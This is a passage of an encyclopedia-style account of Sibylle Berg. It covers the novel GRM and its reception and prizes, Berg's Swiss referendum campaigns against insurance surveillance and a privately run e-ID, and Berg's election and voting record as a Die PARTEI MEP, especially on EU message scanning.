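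*Sibylle Berg • Literaturfestival*, an announcement by the Zurich venue Kaufleuten of a 2026 reading with film, makes the book sound far bleaker. It mentions self-optimisation, social coldness and characters who look for happiness and get lost among illusions and fears of decline. That would fairly describe Berg's first novel, and may be a stock summary of Berg's work. But Lorenz says the book ranges from dystopia to utopia, so the new society is probably not quite as cheerful as the publisher suggests.

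### Berg's view of technology

The harshest statements about people and machines in the novels come from characters or a sarcastic narrator, so they are not necessarily Berg's opinions. The Russian oligarch in *GRM* believes that death is for losers and wants to live forever through technology. He ends up as a brain in a bowl, unable to see, hear or sleep, with phantom pains and thoughts of spring and Netflix. Berg is obviously making fun of him. The AI is harder to interpret. It starts as part of the surveillance system, but by the end it has a better sense of humour than most of the humans and is the only character doing anything about the climate.

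In interviews, Berg blames the owners of technology more than the technology itself. Berg told New Books in German that digitalisation had changed everyone's lives and that many people seemed paralysed by its accelerating pace and by the feeling that a very rich minority was waging war on the poor. Asked about the people of Rochdale, Berg said that they had become dispensable because "financial products generate a bigger surplus value than work", an argument about capitalism that would apply even without AI.

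Berg also said in that interview that everything in *GRM* was true, or had become true in the three years since it came out. This was partly a joke about their own "visionary qualities", and an exaggeration, since Britain in 2022 had no compulsory chips or national basic income. As an example of real-world progress, Berg said that America now had "an armed robot policeman". This was probably a reference to San Francisco, whose supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police robots use deadly force but reversed the decision a week later.

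Berg has described the purpose of the books in different ways. In 2019 they did not want *GRM* to be a wake-up call. "When I write, I want to understand something for myself," they told the news agency Keystone-SDA, according to 1815.ch. By late 2022 Berg recommended *RCE* as "a manual" for fending off the system. Berg may have been half joking, but the novels did become more practical, and the third is almost entirely about how things should work. Berg still called hope "a lousy concept", while admitting that people, Berg included, are too simple-minded to make long-term predictions.

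### Reviews, sales and *Grime*

The German-language reviews of *GRM* were mixed. Ursula März, in Die Zeit, thought the novel both brutal and tender. Carsten Otte, in the Tagesspiegel, asked how the narrator could know everything and still stand outside a system of total surveillance. Berg partly answers this, because even characters who watch others are watched themselves, as when a Chinese spy observes Piet, a British spy. But this doesn't explain why the narrator is free to mock all of them.

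Theisohn (2019), in *Ein dickes Buch kokettiert mit dem Zynismus* ("A Thick Book Flirts with Cynicism") in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, raised the more interesting objection that people in the novel no longer read and own fashionable books only as a label, yet *GRM* was itself a fashionable book. It had a clever advertising campaign, in which young grime artists covered a bookshop display with copies until a rival novel disappeared behind them. Theisohn liked the prose for its dirt and cold anger, but argued that the word "novel" on the cover makes all of it digestible, so that it ends up on coffee tables and wins prizes. He also made fun of critics who write about "tender brutality", perhaps thinking of März. The book did win a prize six months later, but the same objection would apply to almost any angry novel that sells well. Theisohn evidently stayed interested in Berg, as he was to lead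 the introductory conversation at the 2026 reading of *PNR*.

Tim Mohr's English translation, *Grime*, came out on 27 December 2022, without the subtitle *Brainfuck*. New Books in German called it the first of Berg's novels to appear in English with a mainstream publisher. Berg picked Mohr, an American, for his closeness to music and his modern way of thinking.

Charles's review of 13 December 2022 is favourable but also quite critical. He called Mohr's work remarkable and the prose "hilarious, hectoring, hyperbolic", and wrote that no other book had "so thoroughly rattled" him about the future. He also counted the phrase "no more" almost two dozen times, and felt that the novel often read like a comedy routine that Berg was still trying out. He thought it takes dozens of promising sentences to produce a perfect one. He predicted that the book would sell "dozens of copies" in the United States.

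It did much better in Europe. A February 2023 article by Manchester's Finest, also on Berg's site, says *GRM* spent 25 weeks on European bestseller lists, but doesn't name the lists or give a position. When *PNR* came out in October 2025, Kiepenheuer & Witsch put combined sales of *GRM* and *RCE* at more than 200,000 copies.

### The prizes

Berg won the Swiss Book Prize in Basel in November 2019, seven years after failing to win it with *Vielen Dank für das Leben*. The jury had considered 71 books from 45 publishers. According to Swissinfo, Berg received 30,000 francs, and the four other shortlisted authors 3,000 each. They were Simone Lappert (*Der Sprung*), Tabea Steiner (*Balg*), Alain Claude Sulzer (*Unhaltbare Zustände*) and Ivna Žic (*Die Nachkommende*).

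The jury praised *GRM* as "formally avant-garde" and called it a "mind bomb" of emotional force, while Richard singled out its sharp social criticism. Students recorded in the University of Basel's *Tabea Steiner Balg* that the jury's spokesman, Manfred Papst, named three criteria for the prize: a recognisable style, worldliness and urgency. *GRM* fits these criteria very well, and they do not include character or plot, which even friendly reviewers thought weak.

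*Bühne gestürmt, Gipfel erklommen* (2019), another student report from the University of Basel, describes Berg sliding down in the chair at the announcement and then giving the shortest speech of the day. Berg spent part of the speech sympathising with the losers. Weeks earlier, Berg had complained that it was degrading to film nominees' faces in the hope of catching their disappointment.

In early 2020 Berg received the Swiss Grand Prix Literature from the Federal Office of Culture. Unlike the Swiss Book Prize, which is only for books in German, the Grand Prix is open to writers from all of Switzerland's language regions. It recognises a whole body of work, so it also honoured Berg's plays and earlier novels. Mazenauer concluded in Swiss Revue that April that Berg had "finally made it" in their adopted country.

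Berg also won prizes in Germany. *About Sibylle Berg*, an author page from the literature festival lit.COLOGNE, lists two for 2019: the Kassel Literary Prize for Grotesque Humour and the Thuringian Literature Prize, from the state where Berg was born. Kiepenheuer & Witsch adds the Brecht Prize from the city of Augsburg, the playwright's birthplace, and the Johann Peter Hebel Prize from the state of Baden-Württemberg.

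## Campaigns against surveillance and the seat in the European Parliament

In spring 2018, a year before *GRM* came out, Berg helped to force a national vote in Switzerland on whether insurers may have claimants followed. Berg's side lost that vote but won a later one against a digital identity run by private companies. In 2024 Berg entered the European Parliament with a promise to fight surveillance there.

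### The insurance detectives

Swiss insurers had long used private detectives to watch people they suspected of faking an injury or illness. *Nachgeholte Legalisierung von Sozialdetektiven bleibt letztlich ungefährdet* (Burger, 2019), a history of the vote written for the Swissvotes database, explains how this became a national issue. Switzerland's highest court accepted the practice from 2009, but in 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the country because it had no adequate law on such surveillance. The accident insurers stopped, and the state disability insurance followed in 2017.

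Parliament then quickly wrote the missing law. It allowed insurers to secretly film, photograph and record a claimant if they had concrete signs of fraud, but only in a public place or somewhere freely visible from one, such as a balcony. They could also use GPS trackers with a judge's permission. Left-wing members tried and failed to ban the trackers and to require a judge's approval for every kind of observation. The larger chamber passed the law by 141 votes to 51.

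In Switzerland, anyone who collects 50,000 signatures within 100 days can put a new federal law to a popular vote. According to SwissCommunity's *Will insurers be peeping into the bedroom next*, the Social Democrats feared a debate about "social parasites" and joined the campaign only after a small group around Berg and the campaigner Dimitri Rougy had started it. DW's *Thousands back Swiss campaign against 'welfare detectives'* names three other founders: Daniel Graf, who had set up the signature platform Wecollect, the IT expert Hernani Marques and the lawyer Philip Stolkin. The campaign collected 56,025 valid signatures in 62 days.

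It is hard to say how much of this was Berg's doing. Burger describes a citizens' movement "around the writer Sibylle Berg", but Rougy and Graf knew far more about running a campaign. A well-known author was probably most useful at the start, when the group had no party behind it and needed newspaper coverage.

Both sides said they wanted to catch fraudsters. DW reports that the disability insurance had detectives monitor 270 cases in 2016 and found abuse in two thirds of them, or about 180. Supporters expected the law to save millions a year. But the detectives had also watched people in about 90 cases without finding any abuse. Procap (2018), an organisation for people with disabilities, called such surveillance of innocent people extremely humiliating. In parliament, the Social Democrat Hans Stöckli said that his colleagues had recently refused to get tougher on tax offenders.

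Procap also warned that the law put everyone in Switzerland at risk, because any health insurer, accident insurer or public social insurer could order an observation. The law did give insurers that power, but if there were roughly 270 cases a year, the risk to any one person was tiny.

In a campaign text archived by Swissvotes, the opponents claimed that the detectives would have more powers than the police, and more than the intelligence service has against terrorism. This was about half right. Burger notes that criminal law does not provide for surveillance of private places that are visible from outside. During the campaign, the Federal Chancellery also had to correct the official voting booklet because the intelligence service had fewer means against violent extremism than the insurers would get, but the correction did not apply to terrorism.

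The campaign text also said that detectives could now use drones, but Swissinfo concluded that general legal rules excluded drones, night-vision goggles and bugs, although the bill did not explicitly do so. Another opponents' committee used a web address that means "no to the camera in the bedroom". easyvote's *Grundlagetext Sozialversicherungen*, a guide for young voters, suggests that this was misleading, because it lists the bedroom among the places that detectives may not observe. It adds that insurers could watch someone on no more than 30 days within six months, or within a year in justified cases, and had to tell the person afterwards.

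On 25 November 2018, 64.7% of voters accepted the law, and only the cantons of Geneva and Jura rejected it. According to a survey Burger cites, the majority wanted effective action against fraud and believed the observations would stay within the rule of law. The referendum committee had complained to the Federal Court about the faulty booklet, but the court did not deal with the complaint before the vote. The law came into force in October 2019.

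### The digital identity and the Charter

In 2019 the Swiss parliament passed a law on an electronic identity (e-ID) that people could use to identify themselves online. The state would confirm their personal details, but private companies would issue the e-ID and run the system. The most likely provider was SwissSign, which belonged to a group of banks, insurers and state-owned firms.

The government argued that companies, supervised by a federal commission, would develop the technology faster and adapt it better. Opponents, whom Berg supported, replied that the state issues passports and should issue their digital equivalent too. They also worried that a company would learn where and when people logged in. Graf was again among the organisers, together with the association Digitale Gesellschaft.

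On 7 March 2021, 64.4% of voters and every canton rejected the e-ID law, almost the exact reverse of the 2018 result. One likely reason for the difference is that most people never expect an insurer to suspect them of fraud, while nearly everyone could imagine needing an e-ID. The opponents could also offer an obvious alternative, since they opposed private companies running the e-ID, not the e-ID itself.

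Parliament took up that alternative. Under a law of December 2024, the state issues the e-ID free of charge, having one is voluntary, and users keep their data on their own phones. Digitale Gesellschaft supported this version, but other groups forced another referendum because they feared that the e-ID would gradually become compulsory in practice. Voters approved the law on 28 September 2025 with only 50.4% in favour.

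Sibylle Berg's website still describes Berg as "an unsuccessful data protection campaigner". That description fits the vote on the detectives but understates what Berg achieved on the e-ID.

Berg also supported the Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union, a proposal that a group of mostly German politicians, journalists and academics published in late 2016. It aimed to protect people's data and freedom online from companies as well as governments. Critics pointed out that the first draft also called for preventing online abuse and attacks on people's reputations, which could have led platforms to delete lawful opinions. The group revised the text in 2018, but the EU has never adopted it.

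### The candidacy

Die PARTEI nominated Berg in September 2023 for the June 2024 European election. Editors of the satirical magazine Titanic founded the party in 2004. Its name means "The Party" but is also short for a longer name that lists work, the rule of law, animal protection, the promotion of elites and grassroots democracy as its aims. Tischer (2019) notes in *Martin Sonneborn in Brüssel* that the media like to call it a "Spaßpartei" (joke party).

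Martin Sonneborn, the party's chairman and a former editor of Titanic, had been an MEP since 2014. In 2019 the party won a second seat for the comedian Nico Semsrott, who left the party in January 2021 after criticising Sonneborn over a joke that many people considered racist. According to Tischer's *Martin Sonneborn über seine Arbeit in Brüssel*, Sonneborn wanted to enter Parliament in 2024 with "a real writer". Sonneborn has written books about his two terms, so this was presumably a joke at his own expense.

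Berg was second on the list. According to The Swiss Times' *Author Sybille Berg goes to Brussels for German satirical party* (2024), they thanked voters on X the morning after the election and announced that "together we will now put a kind end to surveillance fascism". They also invited anyone to help.

### How 1.9% became two seats

According to the Federal Returning Officer's *2024 European election* (2024), Die PARTEI won 1.9% of the vote and two of Germany's 96 seats. A strictly proportional share would have been 1.8 seats.

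Germany uses the Sainte-Laguë method to turn such fractions into whole seats. Officials divide every party's votes by the same number and round each result to the nearest whole number. If the seats don't add up to 96, they adjust the divisor and try again. With the published percentages, a divisor of 1.028% of the vote per seat reproduces the official result:

| Party | Share of votes | Share divided by 1.028 | Seats |
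|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 13.9% | 13.52 | 14 |
| Volt | 2.6% | 2.53 | 3 |
| Die PARTEI | 1.9% | 1.85 | 2 |
| Tierschutzpartei | 1.4% | 1.36 | 1 |
| ÖDP | 0.6% | 0.58 | 1 |
| Pirates | 0.5% | 0.49 | 0 |

A party therefore needed only about 0.5% of the vote for one seat and 1.5% for two. Die PARTEI had also won two seats in 2019, when its 2.4% fell just short of the roughly 2.5% needed for a third. Its share of the vote fell by a fifth between the two elections, but it kept both seats, so Berg won their seat partly because of rounding.

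The seat also depended on Germany having no threshold in European elections, as has been the case since 2014. With a threshold of 2%, the same result would have left both Berg and Sonneborn without a seat. EU governments agreed in 2018 that large countries should introduce a threshold of at least 2%, and in early 2024 Die PARTEI failed to stop this at Germany's Constitutional Court. According to *German Pirates will not re-enter EU Parliament*, an article on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, the 2024 European election was the last in Germany without a threshold.

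The Pirate Party had fought in Parliament for internet users' rights, and its German MEP Patrick Breyer had been one of the best-known opponents of message scanning. The party lost his seat. Die PARTEI won almost four times as many votes as the Pirate Party, and its MEP Berg wanted to work on the same issue as Breyer.

### Berg as an MEP

Berg took office on 16 July 2024 as a non-attached member, like Sonneborn. The netzpolitik.org article argues that a single MEP can wield a lot of power by managing important legislation, and gives the example of Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who worked on the AI Act. Berg has little chance of such a role, because Parliament's political groups share out most of the speaking time, the committee chairs and the job of steering bills through Parliament. Non-attached members can speak, vote and put questions to the Commission, but they rarely get to negotiate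 a law.

In January 2025 Berg was a full member of the committee on regional development, which deals with EU money for poorer regions, and a substitute on the culture committee. Neither committee is an obvious place to fight surveillance, because the civil liberties committee handles the law on scanning messages. By then, half a year into the term, Berg had made one speech in plenary and submitted one written question.

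Berg's recorded votes show more about their position. From 2021 a temporary EU law allowed email and messaging companies to scan private messages for images of child abuse. Companies could choose whether to scan, but their users could not refuse. Opponents call the scanning "chat control". The law was due to expire in early April 2026, and the Commission wanted to extend it.

In *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026), published by the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, the lawyer Stephan Dreyer writes that mass scanning finds many images and seems effective for removing them and pursuing the perpetrators. But it also searches everyone's private messages without any suspicion, and mistakes can send innocent people's private pictures to reporting agencies. Dreyer would prefer targeted orders in cases of concrete suspicion and better-equipped investigators.

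Parliament voted on the extension on 11 March 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), Berg supported a motion to reject it outright, which failed by 172 votes to 435. Members then amended the text and passed it by 458 votes to 103, with 63 abstentions. Berg voted against it, as did the liberal FDP's five MEPs and many from the far-right AfD. Most of the Greens had also wanted to reject the extension but accepted the amended version.

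The extension came back to Parliament on 26 March, and MEPs rejected it by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Sonneborn voted against it. Berg had gone to Brussels for votes like this one, but she does not appear in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) for that decision. MEPs miss votes for many reasons, including illness, and her vote would not have changed the result.

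The victory did not last long, because the proposal returned in July for a second reading. At that stage a text from the national governments stands unless an absolute majority of all MEPs rejects it, so an absence helps it as much as a vote in favour. Opponents fell short on 9 July, and voluntary scanning became possible again. They won an absolute majority, however, for an amendment protecting encrypted messages, according to Greens/EFA's *Chatcontrol return a dangerous precedent for democracy and privacy*.

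On 11 March, Berg voted with the majority for the EU to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, an international treaty meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights and democracy. Parliament approved this by 455 votes to 101, with most of the opposition coming from the far right. Berg was more sceptical of police cooperation and abstained on an agreement between the EU police agency Europol and Ecuador, which 586 members supported.

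### Berg's programme

According to Berg's website, their aims in Parliament are to inform the public about planned surveillance measures, give scientists a platform, and fight poverty and discrimination. They also want to explain their vision of a new social system "after the peaceful abolition of capitalism".

Berg links surveillance to capitalism. In a 2022 interview reprinted on their website, they said that one of the questions behind *GRM* was how the loss of privacy relates to capitalism's recurring crises. In the same interview they called the EU "deeply neoliberal" and complained that its statutes prescribe growth and profit. The EU treaty does list growth as a goal, alongside full employment and social progress, but it does not list profit. Berg did not treat leaving the EU as a solution, and said that with Brexit Britain had merely exchanged one neoliberal direction for another.

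A June 2024 headline on the site quotes Berg as "in favour of the EU joining Switzerland". This is a joke, but Berg has twice used Swiss referendums to challenge a law, and EU citizens have no such right at the European level.

The European Parliament cannot abolish capitalism, and it cannot formally propose a law, which is the Commission's job. Berg's stated aim is only to "explain" the alternative, which a novelist can do without a seat. *PNR*, with its 93 proposals for a constitution, is a much more detailed attempt than Berg could fit into a plenary speech, which usually lasts about a minute for a non-attached member.

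### The complaint about satirists

Critics of Die PARTEI's MEPs say they take seats, salaries and staff budgets from politicians who would do the work. Sonneborn invited this criticism. In 2014 he announced that the party's MEPs would each resign after a month so that as many as possible could collect the allowance for departing members, but this did not happen. He also promised to alternate between voting yes and no, though he has made exceptions for decisions he thought important. He has not yet replied to several voters who have sent him public questions since 2024.

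Defenders of satirists in parliament usually argue that they make people pay attention to an institution they would otherwise ignore. There is some support for this, as Tischer recommended Sonneborn's first book about Brussels as the best possible preparation for the 2019 European election. Sonneborn and Berg also don't seem to vote at random. They voted the same way on the AI convention, on Ecuador and in both decisions of 11 March on the scanning law, and their votes in those two decisions were consistent with each other.

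The argument that the seats would otherwise go to harder-working people is also weaker than it sounds, because nobody can know who would have won them, and a more diligent MEP might well have voted for the scanning. For voters whose main concern is privacy, Berg's two votes in March probably mattered more than many speeches would have.

Berg says they are doing what they can "within very limited possibilities". This fairly describes a non-attached member's influence on legislation, but it doesn't explain why Berg has submitted only one written question. Every MEP, with or without a group, may submit up to 20 in any three months, and the Commission has to reply.
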